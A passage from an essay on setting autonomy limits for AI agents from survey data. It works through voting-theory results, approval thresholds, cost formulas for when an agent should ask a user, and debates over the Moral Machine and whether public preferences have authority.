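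But behaviour depends heavily on the default. Suppose that, of 100 users, 30 would change the setting to get automatic approval, 30 would change it to get manual approval, and 40 would keep whatever the default was. With the same preferences, 30 per cent of users would have automatic approval if the default were manual, and 70 per cent if it were automatic. Part of the rise in automatic approval in Anthropic's February figures may have been users gradually getting round to changing a setting they never liked. Since August the default has pushed users towards automatic approval, so wide use of auto mode would now be poor evidence that people had chosen it.

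Usage records also leave out people who never sign up. If a bank offers a bill-paying agent to 1,000 customers, 200 sign up and 80 of those turn on automatic payment, the bank can truthfully report that 40 per cent of users prefer it. Those 80 are only 8 per cent of the customers who got the offer. Some of the 800 who declined may not have trusted an agent with their money, and only a survey would reach them.

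A company could reduce the first problem by assigning new users different defaults at random and seeing how many change them. If its agent pays users' bills, the company could also show users a few payments they approved the week before and ask whether they would approve them again. Combining these records with a survey of people who declined to use the agent would give a better basis for the default than either source alone.

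When an agent screens job applications, the approval records show only the recruiters' decisions, so applicants have to be asked for their views. A recruiter who approves 97 per cent of proposed rejections may trust the agent, be short of time or be following the employer's priorities, but none of these amounts to consent from the applicants. Applying for the job doesn't show consent either, since applicants may not know that an agent will read their application and may need the work too much to refuse.

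## Turning ratings into a rule for an agent

Before an agent can use a table of ratings to decide when to stop, someone has to combine the answers, decide whose answers to include, weigh them against safety and the law, and work out which actions the result covers. Two organisations could start from the same ratings, make each of these decisions sensibly, and end up with different limits.

### One set of ratings, three limits

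The survey of AI users by Wheeler and colleagues shows how much depends on the way of combining answers. Across all 45 tasks, respondents wanted an AI to do the following amounts of the work. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

| Amount of the task | Share of answers | Share wanting at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 100% |
| A little | 17.7% | 84.1% |
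| A moderate amount | 25.6% | 66.4% |
| A lot | 25.8% | 40.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The most common answer is, narrowly, "a lot". The median, or middle answer, is "a moderate amount", and the mean of 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4 is closest to the same answer. An acceptance threshold of 80 per cent gives "a little". A threshold of two thirds does too, because just 66.4 per cent accept "a moderate amount" or more, though a gap that small could easily be noise. Only 15 per cent support full autonomy.

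No real agent should use these limits, because the pooled figures combine tasks as different as making flashcards and managing medication, and the amount of work an agent does doesn't determine who has the final say. But the same calculation can be applied to a single domain. In mental health, 68.2 per cent of respondents wanted at least some automation, so an 80 per cent threshold would keep AI out entirely. In personal finance the figure was 81.3 per cent, which meets the threshold, but the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the true figure could be below 80.

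*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of AI models that make recommendations to groups, distinguishes between applying a rule for combining preferences and having the authority to choose that rule. If a model hasn't been told how to combine the members' ratings and gives the group a single recommendation, it has chosen the rule for them. A company that announces "our users want a moderate amount of automation" has also chosen a rule for its users, perhaps without noticing.

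Reading the last column of the table as acceptance also assumes that anyone who wants more automation would also accept less of it. This is usually plausible, but some people may want an agent to do either all of a job or none of it, because checking half-finished work takes longer than doing it themselves. If a third of those who chose "the entire amount" felt this way, acceptance of "a little" would fall from 84.1 to 79.1 per cent, and the 80 per cent threshold would allow no automation.

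The limit can also be set too low, because respondents named the amount they wanted, and someone who wants a moderate amount may accept a lot. Asking people for the range they find acceptable would help with both problems. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) extends median rules to such ranges. In a simple version, the organisers would take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends, and use the second as the limit.

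### What a threshold implies about costs

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm of a limit that is too loose with the harm of one that is too tight. Suppose that raising the limit to level *L* costs each person who wants less than *L* an amount *u*, for unwanted autonomy, and gains each person who wants at least *L* an amount *r*, for the restriction it removes. If *A(L)* is the share who want at least *L*, the increase is worthwhile when

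*A(L)* × *r* ≥ (1 − *A(L)*) × *u*, or *A(L)* ≥ *u*/(*u* + *r*).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. If both harms are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which gives the median. If unwanted autonomy is four times as bad as the other harm, the threshold is 80 per cent. Someone who proposes an 80 per cent threshold should therefore be able to explain why unwanted autonomy is about four times as bad, or give another reason for the number.

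For the default setting of a bill-paying agent, a threshold above one half seems right, because a user whose default is too loose may lose money before noticing, while one whose default is too tight can change it in a few minutes. Users can't undo a binding limit, so restriction does more harm and the same reasoning gives a lower threshold. With a screening agent, the employer gains from looser limits and applicants bear much of the harm. Adding up their gains and losses requires deciding how much an employer's saved hour counts against an applicant's lost interview, which can't be determined from the formula.

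### Why the median is hard to beat

One reason to use the median is that, if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other level, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. A person's preferences are single-peaked if they have one favourite level and like the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Someone whose favourite is "a moderate amount" must then prefer "a lot" to "the entire amount", but may rank "a lot" above or below "a little".

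The proof, which Vlek (2009) sets out in *Duncan Black*, can be applied to the pooled ratings. In a vote between "a moderate amount" and "a lot", about 59 per cent choose "a moderate amount", because their favourite is that or less. Against "a little", it gets about 66 per cent, from everyone whose favourite is "a moderate amount" or more. Each majority also prefers it to any more distant option on the other side, so it wins every pairing.

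The median is also hard to manipulate with strategic answers. Suppose five people share a household account and want the agent to pay bills alone up to limits of $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The mean is $174 and the median is $100. If the person who wants $500 claims to want $2,000, the mean rises to $474, close to the $500 they want, but the median stays at $100. They could change the median only by naming a figure below $100, which would lower it.

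Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that a family of rules has this property. He considered rules that use only each person's favourite level, treat everyone equally and never choose a level if everyone prefers another. If preferences are single-peaked, every such rule that gives nobody a reason to lie takes the median of the real answers and some fixed ballots that the organisers add beforehand.

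Acceptance thresholds belong to this family. With 100 respondents, an 80 per cent threshold is the same as adding 79 ballots for "none" and 20 for "the entire amount", then taking the median of all 199. The result is always the amount preferred by the 21st most cautious respondent. Saporiti (2006), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, notes that economists call such rules positional dictators, because the person at a fixed position in the ordering always decides. A regulator can therefore require broad acceptance without encouraging people to exaggerate. Moulin's theorem requires fewer fixed ballots than voters, but the organisers choose where to place them, and that choice sets the threshold.

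Most survey respondents have little reason to exaggerate, since they don't expect their answers to affect any rules. That would change if a company announced that the results would determine its agents' limits, and an industry group or a union told its members how to answer.

All of this depends on single-peaked preferences, which people don't always have. Suppose an agent could ask about every bill, ask only about unusual ones, or never ask. A third of users prefer these options in that order. Another third prefer "unusual ones", then "never", then "every bill". The rest prefer "never", then "every bill", then "unusual ones", because if the agent asks about only some bills, they can't remember which ones they still need to check. Users then prefer "every bill" to "unusual ones", "unusual ones" to "never", and "never" to "every bill", each by two to one. No option beats both of the others,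 and the median favourite, "unusual ones", loses to "every bill".

### When people judge several things at once

A bigger difficulty is that a single scale may not capture autonomy. Wheeler and colleagues argue that people may judge execution, leadership and final authority separately. Their data give this some support, since how much collaboration people thought a task needed was unrelated to how much of it they wanted the AI to do, after adjusting for other factors.

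With more than one dimension, there is usually no equivalent of the median that wins every vote. The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how special the exceptions are. As McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) restate his result in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, a package is safe from defeat only if the voters who would change it pair off exactly, with each pair wanting to move it in opposite directions. (The result assumes that at most one voter likes the package best.)

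An example shows what happens otherwise. Nora, Omar and Lena rate from 0 to 10 how much of the bill-paying work the agent should do and how much of the final say it should have. Nora wants 2 for both. Omar wants 8 for work and 2 for final say. Lena, who doesn't mind paperwork but hates making decisions, wants 5 for work and 8 for final say. Each person prefers the combination of work and final say closest to their own ratings, and the table gives the distances.

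| Package (work, final say) | Nora (2, 2) | Omar (8, 2) | Lena (5, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Shared (4, 4) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Independent (6, 5) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The cautious package takes the median on each question. Yet Nora and Lena prefer the shared package to the cautious one, Omar and Lena prefer the independent package to the shared one, and Nora and Omar prefer the cautious package to the independent one. If the three vote between two packages and then between the winner and the third, the package that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

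In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that, with several dimensions and fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can normally lead from almost any package to almost any other, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

The result describes what a determined organiser could do, and ordinary procedures are probably less erratic. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that plausible series of votes will probably end near the centre of opinion. Requiring a larger majority can also help. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) show in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that no alternative can win 64 per cent of the vote against the average voter's favourite package if, roughly, opinion gathers around a centre instead of splitting into camps. Under those conditions, requiring about two-thirds support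 to change an existing limit would stop the cycling.

For most agents, the survey can be simpler. An autonomy limit mainly has to specify who has the final say, so the survey can describe the work the agent does, keep that fixed, and ask only who should have the final say. The answers then fall on a single scale again, and the median or a threshold works as before. The result holds only for the work described, so if the agent later takes over more of it, the company needs to ask again.

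### Whose answers go in

Users can each set their own limit for a bill-paying agent, which doesn't require combining anyone's answers. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which 203 Americans set data permissions for an imagined future assistant. They agreed unanimously on few requests, and one person might share their location for one purpose but not for another. If payments are similar, any single limit would be wrong for many users, which is a good reason to let them choose their own. Combined answers can still help choose the default, since most new users haven't told the agent anything yet.

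A screening agent needs one limit for everyone who applies, so it matters who the organisers ask. Suppose 70 recruiters would accept up to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the recruiter only approves the agent's decisions, and 30 applicants would accept only up to level 2, where the recruiter and the agent share the work. The median is level 4, the mean is 3.4, and the highest level that at least 80 per cent accept is level 2. If the organisers asked 85 recruiters and 15 applicants with the same views, that 80 per cent rule would set the limit at level 4.

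Averaging people's preferences can give a minority less than its share. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a method that other researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. The method turns each person's answers into weights on the features of a case, averages the weights across people, and picks the option that scores highest under the averages. For a screening agent, the features might be how fast an applicant gets an answer and how likely a human is to read the application.

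Feffer and colleagues modelled a population with two groups whose members agree among themselves, and looked only at cases where the groups disagree. If each group's weights are pictured as an arrow, the average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's. In this model, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes when the arrows are further apart. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes if the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13 per cent if they are 150 degrees apart, which means the groups want nearly opposite things.

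These figures assume honest answers. If the minority exaggerates, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches the majority's true weights. Whenever the two groups reach a point where neither gains by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. With a minority of 30 per cent, such a point exists unless the arrows are more than about 155 degrees apart. Members of a group don't need to coordinate for this to happen, provided they know the group sizes and the average.

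The model is deliberately simple. Real recruiters disagree with one another, as do real applicants, and some people have been both. But the other ways of combining answers also have problems. Taking the median of each weight discourages lying in this model, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the answers of one person drawn at random would give the minority its exact share on average and leave nobody a reason to lie, but few applicants would accept it as a way to settle how employers treat them.

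Ranking methods have the same problem. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) tried Borda voting, in which each option earns points according to its place in people's rankings. It worked well on average for dilemmas about self-driving cars, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the principles.

A more direct protection is to count each group separately and require enough support in all of them. If at least 60 per cent of recruiters and at least 60 per cent of applicants must accept a level, the result in the example is level 2 however many recruiters answer. This gives each group a veto over looser limits, so someone has to justify which groups get one. The rule also protects only the groups the organisers thought of. For example, parents returning to work could be 5 per cent of applicants, and the agent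 might fail them in a way that most other applicants don't mind.

### The lowest of three limits

People's answers are only one input. If *S* is the highest level that experts judge safe, *W* the highest that the law allows and *P* the highest that people accept, a natural rule is

limit = min(*S*, *W*, *P*).

Users may allow an agent to do more than is safe. Suppose 80 per cent of users would let an agent pay any bill up to $500 alone, and the law sets no cap below $1,000. Experts find that forged invoices nearly always come from payees the user has never paid before, and judge that payments to new payees are safe only up to $150. The limit for new payees is then $150. Most users who said $500 probably weren't thinking about forged invoices, so their answer is little reason to set a higher limit. A user with savings who understands the risk might still reasonably want $500, which is an argument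 for making $150 a default that users can change.

In the screening case, people may allow less autonomy than is safe. Suppose experts judge an agent safe at level 5, where it rejects applicants alone, because it wrongly rejects 30 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. The law allows level 4, where a recruiter must sign. Applicants accept only level 3, where the agent ranks them and the recruiter decides, so the limit is level 3. If recruiters who work this way wrongly reject 36 in 1,000, six more qualified people per 1,000 lose an interview than if the agent worked alone. The organisers should show applicants that figure before they answer, since some would change their minds and others would accept six more wrong rejections to have a human decide.

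The rule can pick an unsafe level when less autonomy isn't safer. Recruiters often go along with an AI's recommendations, so experts might find the screening agent safe at levels 1 and 2, where the recruiter reads the applications, and at level 5, with automatic checks and regular audits, but unsafe at levels 3 and 4, where everyone relies on a recruiter who barely checks the AI's work. If the law and the public both allow up to level 4, the formula gives min(5, 4, 4) = 4, which is unsafe. It is better to list the safe levels, the legal levels and the levels people accept, then choose the highest level that appears on all three lists, which here is level 2.

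Taking the lowest of several rough estimates also makes a limit stricter than anyone intended. Suppose the true safe, legal and accepted amounts are all $200, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be $50 too high or $50 too low. The lowest is $250 only if all three are too high, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is $150, so the limit averages $162.50. That extra margin may be sensible for payments to strangers, but for ordinary bills it mostly makes the agent ask unnecessary questions.

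### From survey tasks to an agent's actions

One of Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios is "finding and booking flights, hotels, and transit", which combines a harmless search with a purchase that may be non-refundable. A designer has to split such tasks into single actions and give each its own rule, as in this example for household bills.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
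| Read an invoice in the user's email | Nothing to undo | Act alone |
| Schedule a $60 payment to a usual payee for Friday | Yes, until Friday | Act alone and notify the user |
| Pay someone the user has never paid | Often not | Ask |
| Dispute a charge with the supplier | Only partly | Ask, and show the draft |

Most users can approve each of two permissions separately and still object to an agent that has both. Suppose three users vote on whether an agent may add payees alone and whether it may make payments alone. One says yes to both, one would allow only adding payees, and one would allow only payments. Each permission passes by two to one, yet two of the three object to an agent that does both, because it could add a fraudster and pay them. *The Condorcet set* analyses linked questions, where voting on each separately can give contradictory results and the outcome can depend on which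 question comes first. Designers should ask about risky combinations directly. They should also cap total payments, or an agent with a $500 limit per payment could pay a $900 invoice in two parts.

No survey will cover every action. For actions a survey misses, a designer can look at features that make people want to be asked first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility, effects on other people, the agent's confidence that it has understood the user, cost, and whether the action is new in that context. It recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action, including every purchase. Applied strictly, this rule would make users approve each electricity bill, and many would soon stop reading the requests.

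A designer could use survey answers to turn the features into a finer rule. Suppose 75 per cent of people would let an agent pay a $60 electricity bill alone, and comparisons between surveyed actions suggest that a new payee lowers acceptance by 35 points and an irreversible payment by another 10. The designer could then predict that about 30 per cent would let the agent send a $60 deposit to a new landlord by bank transfer, which the survey did not cover. The prediction assumes that the effects add up, and it is least reliable for actions unlike any in the survey. The agent should ask before taking such an action, and the company can add it to the next survey.

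A rule that requires approval only for actions beyond the user's request can miss actions the user wants to confirm. Yan gives the example of a user who has asked for an airport ride but may still want to confirm the booking. In Yan's experiment, one version of the agent used an AI model to decide which of its 18 actions needed the user's approval. The model sent 10 of them to the user, including all 7 that went beyond the request. But it made the same decisions for every participant, so it couldn't allow for differences in what users wanted to confirm.

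The answer options can help distinguish one-time permission from a standing rule. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no and request to be asked again next time. Someone who approves a payment but wants to be asked next time has given permission only for that payment. Without that option, a designer might mistake the approval for a standing rule.

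### The price of asking and of not asking

Even a well-chosen list of actions leaves borderline cases, where the agent has to weigh the cost of interrupting someone against the cost of a mistake. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard rule, under which a system defers when its own expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of asking. For a payment, let *q* be the chance that it is wrong, *h* the loss if it is, *r* the share of wrong payments the user would catch, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask if

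*q* × *h* > *q* × (1 − *r*) × *h* + *c*, which simplifies to *q* × *r* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose each interruption costs the user $0.25 of their time, and they catch half of the wrong payments they are asked about. If one in 2,000 payments to usual payees is wrong, asking is worthwhile above $1,000. If one in 200 payments to new payees is wrong, asking is worthwhile above $100. An agent can use these two thresholds as its rule, and they are far enough apart that a single cap for all payments would work badly.

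The share of mistakes that users catch isn't fixed. If constant requests make them careless and they catch only one wrong payment in ten, the amounts rise to $5,000 and $500. Applying the formula literally would now stop the agent from asking about a $300 payment to a stranger. A better response is to drop the requests about small, familiar bills, so that users start reading the others again. Each unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer and can also make users less likely to catch later mistakes.

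The formula leaves out the value some users place on making the decision themselves. If they value that at more than the $0.25 an interruption costs, the agent should ask every time.

An agent can sometimes avoid asking a question by finding the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how many failed searches an agent should make before it asks a human. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A bill-paying agent that notices a doubled electricity bill could likewise check last winter's bills before asking the user. But searching can only replace questions about facts. If the user has reserved the decision to pay, the agent must still ask for permission, whatever it finds.

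An agent's question is most useful before anything irreversible has happened. A screening agent should stop and ask before it sends rejections, while the recruiter can still change the result without harming the applicant.

The employer and the applicants will disagree about how often the agent should stop for review. Suppose it proposes to reject 1,900 of 2,000 applicants, 12 of them wrongly, and a recruiter who reviews every rejection would catch 4 of the 12. At two minutes each and $40 an hour, the reviews cost about $2,530, or $630 for each wrong rejection caught. If the recruiter reviews only the 300 rejections the agent is least sure about and catches 3 wrong ones, the cost is $400, or about $130 each. Reviewing the other 1,600 would catch one more and cost over $2,100. Few employers would pay that much to give one more applicant an interview, though the applicant might think it worth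 the money.

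## Whether public preferences have any authority over the limits

An employer and its applicants can disagree about how much human review is worth paying for, and surveying more people won't show whose answer the employer has to follow. That depends on whether the answers have authority. A weather forecast gives people a reason to take an umbrella because it is probably right, but nobody has to obey it. A town council's parking rule binds even drivers who can prove it is a mistake, because of who made it and how. Public preferences about AI agents could be evidence of what the limits should be, like the forecast, or binding, like the parking rule, or neither.

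### The claim to a say

The case for giving public preferences authority starts from the power that the limits have over people. The limit on an agent that screens job applications determines whether a human reads an application, and applicants can't change that limit and can avoid it only by not applying. A common view in democratic theory is that people subject to a power have a claim to a say in its terms. They don't have to show that they would use that say wisely, just as voters don't have to pass an exam.

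If the public has no say, someone else still chooses the limit. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, writes that small groups inside AI companies often decide the rules for AI behaviour in private, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of what users prefer. Siu helps run the Stanford lab that holds deliberative polls with such companies, but thinks voluntary experiments are not enough and wants policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, are sceptical of preferences, but they also think AI systems used to exercise power over people should follow standards that are legitimate as well as fair.

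A company can argue that its customers already have a say because they can leave. This holds for an agent that pays bills, since a user who dislikes its limit can change the setting or cancel. But when an agent screens job applicants, the customer is the employer, so the applicants can do neither.

The public can have a claim to a say over the limits without having a claim to have surveys obeyed. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that an unpopular law can be legitimate in a democracy if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. Nobody elects survey respondents or can vote them out, and people outside the sample have no part in the result. An elected legislature can therefore overrule a survey about screening agents without denying the public its say.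 A company that overrules the survey can't offer the same defence, but following it wouldn't give the public power over the limit either, because the company could stop following it next year.

### The Moral Machine

Researchers have already argued about this question for self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw accidents in which a car would kill one group or another, depending on whether it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. They strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher social status.

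Awad and colleagues gave a practical reason to consider these preferences, but did not conclude that cars should simply follow them. If ethicists agreed on rules that the public rejected, people might refuse to use self-driving cars, and the ethicists' work would be useless. A German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by age in 2017. Awad and colleagues accepted that policymakers might reasonably do the same, but warned that they would have to explain the decision and face a backlash when a car killed children.

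This treats preferences as a way to forecast public anger, which a government may need to do even if the anger is unjustified. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* is harsher, arguing that the experiment had very little to do with ethics and was essentially a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology.

Three of the Moral Machine researchers also worked on a more ambitious use of the data. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the choices of 1.3 million people to model each person's preferences, then combined the models into one. In an emergency, a self-driving car would use the combined model to predict how these people would vote on its options, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it. Noothigattu and colleagues reasoned that cars need an answer even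 though ethicists have disagreed for centuries, and that combining people's opinions can supply one.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using survey data in place of moral facts. In a talk abstract, *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne goes further and calls theories of computational social choice, the study of algorithms for combining preferences, a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022) gives some of his reasons in a summary with the same title: the participants were unusually keen on technology, they reacted without reasoning, and adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. Etienne says people settle ethical questions by arguing about them rather than by voting.

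Before a real vote, people can hear arguments and try to persuade one another, and afterwards they can campaign to reverse the result. A simulated vote inside a car allows none of this, so it could endanger democracy even though it is a kind of vote.

Defenders of the data reply that researchers can let people reason before they answer, as deliberative polls do. They also argue that combining many people's moral views cancels out individual mistakes, a claim Noothigattu and colleagues quote from earlier work. That works for mistakes that differ from person to person. But if most people share a prejudice against applicants with foreign names, averaging their answers preserves it.

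The philosopher John Harris compared the Moral Machine to finding out whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reply that although majorities can be wrong, it doesn't follow that they usually are. They add that research has cast doubt on whether philosophers' moral intuitions are any more reliable than other people's. Harris's comparison fits some questions better than others. Whether an agent may treat applicants differently because of their religion doesn't depend on what people want, but whether it should pay a bill on Friday or on the due date depends almost entirely on their preferences.

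The experiment's format may have produced some of the preferences it found. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made people choose between two groups, 96.1 per cent would save children rather than the elderly. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, 77.3 per cent chose it. Only that option didn't mention killing, but with different wording, 61.1 per cent still chose it.

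Awad and colleagues replied that more than 585,000 of their participants could adjust their results with sliders, and that the preference for the young remained strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that these people didn't want to contradict the choices they had just made. A government that required cars to spare the young based on the 39.61 million decisions might therefore have imposed a rule that most people didn't want. A survey about hiring could have the same flaw if respondents were able to choose only whether an agent or a recruiter should reject applicants, and not an agent whose decisions applicants can appeal.

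In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agreed with their critics that policy experts should settle ethical trade-offs, not a referendum. But they wanted the experts to know what citizens prefer, so that the experts could either follow those preferences or prepare to explain why they hadn't. They also suggested using public preferences to break ties when experts disagree. This would give the preferences some authority, but only over questions the experts had left open.

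### Preferences as evidence to weigh

Savulescu and colleagues treat public support as a reason in favour of a policy that other reasons can outweigh. They reject simply following opinion polls because that lets a majority impose its prejudices on a minority. They also reject ignoring polls, since that leaves policymakers with moral theories that contradict one another and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers.

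The procedure called collective reflective equilibrium in practice adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's version, a person adjusts their judgements about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The collective version starts from public opinion. The organisers first check that the answers come from a representative group who understood the question, and that irrelevant changes of wording don't alter them. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what people do. A group that may include ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people then tests the remaining preferences against several ethical theories. Preferences that fit most of the theories have a strong claim to shape policy, while the group dismisses any that most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are.

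Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine data with three theories. Under utilitarianism, the best choice is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Kantian ethics, as they apply it, forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Contractualism, in their simplified version, favours the rule people would choose if they didn't know which person in the situation they would be. The public's preference for saving women over men conflicts with all three. Utilitarianism and contractualism support saving the larger number, as most of the public does, so Savulescu and colleagues let that preference count even though it conflicts with strict Kantian equality.

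The same procedure can be applied to the screening agent. Suppose the public wants the agent to arrange interviews by itself, but wants a recruiter to read every application before it is rejected, except those from an unpopular religious minority. Letting the agent arrange interviews passes easily, and the exception for the minority fails under every theory. The theories may disagree about requiring the recruiter's review. A Kantian could argue that applicants deserve an answer from someone who can give reasons for it. A utilitarian would drop the review if the agent did more good alone. A contractualist, not knowing whether they would be the applicant or the employer, would have to weigh the protection against the burden it imposes.

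Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready way to resolve a split like this, though they think public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree than where ethical theories agree. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a later discussion of the method, concedes that it isn't clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way.

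The method also gives a lot of power to whoever picks the theories. A policy supported by two theories out of three loses its majority if someone adds two more that oppose it. Savulescu and colleagues can reply that the group has to give its reasons, and that its policy then goes to the democratic process, which may reject it. That is a fair reply, but it means the authority in their scheme comes from democratic institutions, and the survey data help those institutions decide well.

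### Adapted preferences, other people's lives and rights

People's preferences adapt to what is available to them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, citing Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Someone who has sent out 200 job applications and never heard back from a person may say that automatic rejections are fine. If a survey counts this answer as acceptance, its results can be used to justify continuing the poor treatment that led to the answer.

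But anyone can use this objection to dismiss an inconvenient answer. A bank could say that customers who want to approve every payment are merely used to doing so. It is better to test for adaptation than to assume it. Researchers could have a recruiter explain the decision to some job applicants, then ask those applicants again whether they mind automatic rejections. If they still don't mind, there is little reason to overrule them.

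Many preferences about agents also concern other people's lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy an AI model that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't show that the model should do it. Copyright holders might deserve a veto, whatever the majority likes. Similarly, a retired person who will never apply for another job can vote for faster hiring at no risk to themselves.

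The views of people with no personal stake can still matter. Adults who would never work in a factory had good reason to oppose child labour. But a retired person's view of what is fair to applicants differs from an applicant's willingness to run a risk, and a survey that adds the two together hides the difference.

Some protections shouldn't depend on surveys. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that using the majority's moral intuitions may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Paulo and colleagues point out that in a constitutional democracy, a majority's preference can become law only if it respects fundamental rights. An agent that rejects applicants because of their religion would therefore be unacceptable even if 95 per cent of the public approved.

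Appealing to rights settles less when people disagree about which rights exist. For example, it is far from obvious that every applicant has a right to have a person read their application. A legislature or court has to decide that, and it could reasonably consider how much the protection matters to applicants and why. Survey results can't justify taking away protections that people already have a right to, but they can inform the debate about new ones.

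### Norms for the agent's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems even when they are free of prejudice. They argue that people build their preferences from deeper values, so preferences change with context, and sometimes a person has no settled preference between two options. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. People's stated preferences would then provide information about those norms.

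For a general assistant, they suggest that good behaviour includes leaving hard choices to the user, refusing to harm others, and not carrying a user's preferences from one context to another without good reason. An agent that pays bills could follow the norms of a good bookkeeper, who pays what the client owes, keeps the receipts and asks before sending money to a stranger. An agent that screens applicants could take on a fair recruiter's duties, such as judging people by relevant qualifications. It would owe applicants these duties even if the employer had never asked for them.

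Someone still has to decide what the norms are, and a company that does this by surveying people seems to be relying on preferences again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society has to choose the norms collectively, but people would be asked a different question. A busy user might answer yes to "Would you let the agent pay someone new?" and no to "Should a good bookkeeper pay someone new without asking?" The second answer is a judgement about good work, so other people can challenge it and ask for reasons. A company could put both questions to the same users, and if the answers hardly differed, the move from preferences to norms would matter less than it seems.

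Norms borrowed from human jobs may also suit an agent badly. A bookkeeper asks about a new payee partly because checking one takes time, whereas an agent might compare the account number with official records in a second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people can negotiate new norms for each system. But the more those norms depart from familiar jobs, the less people can rely on experience to judge them.

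The people concerned may also disagree. Where an agent has little effect on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little loss in letting each person use an agent that follows their own goals, which fits the bill-paying case well. For other cases, they suggest norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Relying on hypothetical agreement is riskier in hiring, because an employer could claim, without asking any applicants, that reasonable ones would have agreed to its agent.

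### Why an average is not consent

A person who would have signed a contract, but didn't, has not entered into one. Consent comes from a particular person, covers a particular action, and requires that the person knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse.

If 80 of 100 neighbours say in a survey that they would lend a stranger their bicycle, the stranger still can't take one from the other 20. The stranger must also ask the 80 before taking theirs, because saying what you would accept is different from giving permission. An average of survey answers about AI agents has the same two problems, since it includes people who said no, and even those who said yes haven't authorised anything.

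Users of a bill-paying agent can easily give real consent. They can name the payees, set a maximum and withdraw the permission later. A survey can help a company choose a starting maximum of $100, but a user who has never seen that figure hasn't agreed to it. The company should therefore show it during sign-up.

Consent is harder to get from job applicants. *What should AI see?* quotes a European Commission expert group that wanted user agreements to go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it". A checkbox labeled "I agree to automated screening" fails this test if the only alternative is not to apply. Ticking it would mean more if applicants could choose a human reader without waiting longer or harming their chances.

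Democracies bind people without their individual consent, so a limit can be legitimate even if some people haven't consented to it. People who oppose a tax still have to pay it, but they can vote, go to court and campaign for a different tax. A survey gives people none of these powers. Before its results can bind anyone who disagrees, an institution that does give people these powers needs to adopt them.

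Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people in charge should be able to justify an AI system's standards to each person with a stake, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. An 80 per cent threshold doesn't automatically meet this condition. If a screening agent fails parents returning to work, the fact that most other applicants didn't mind gives those parents no reason to accept its standards.

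### A ceiling based on risk

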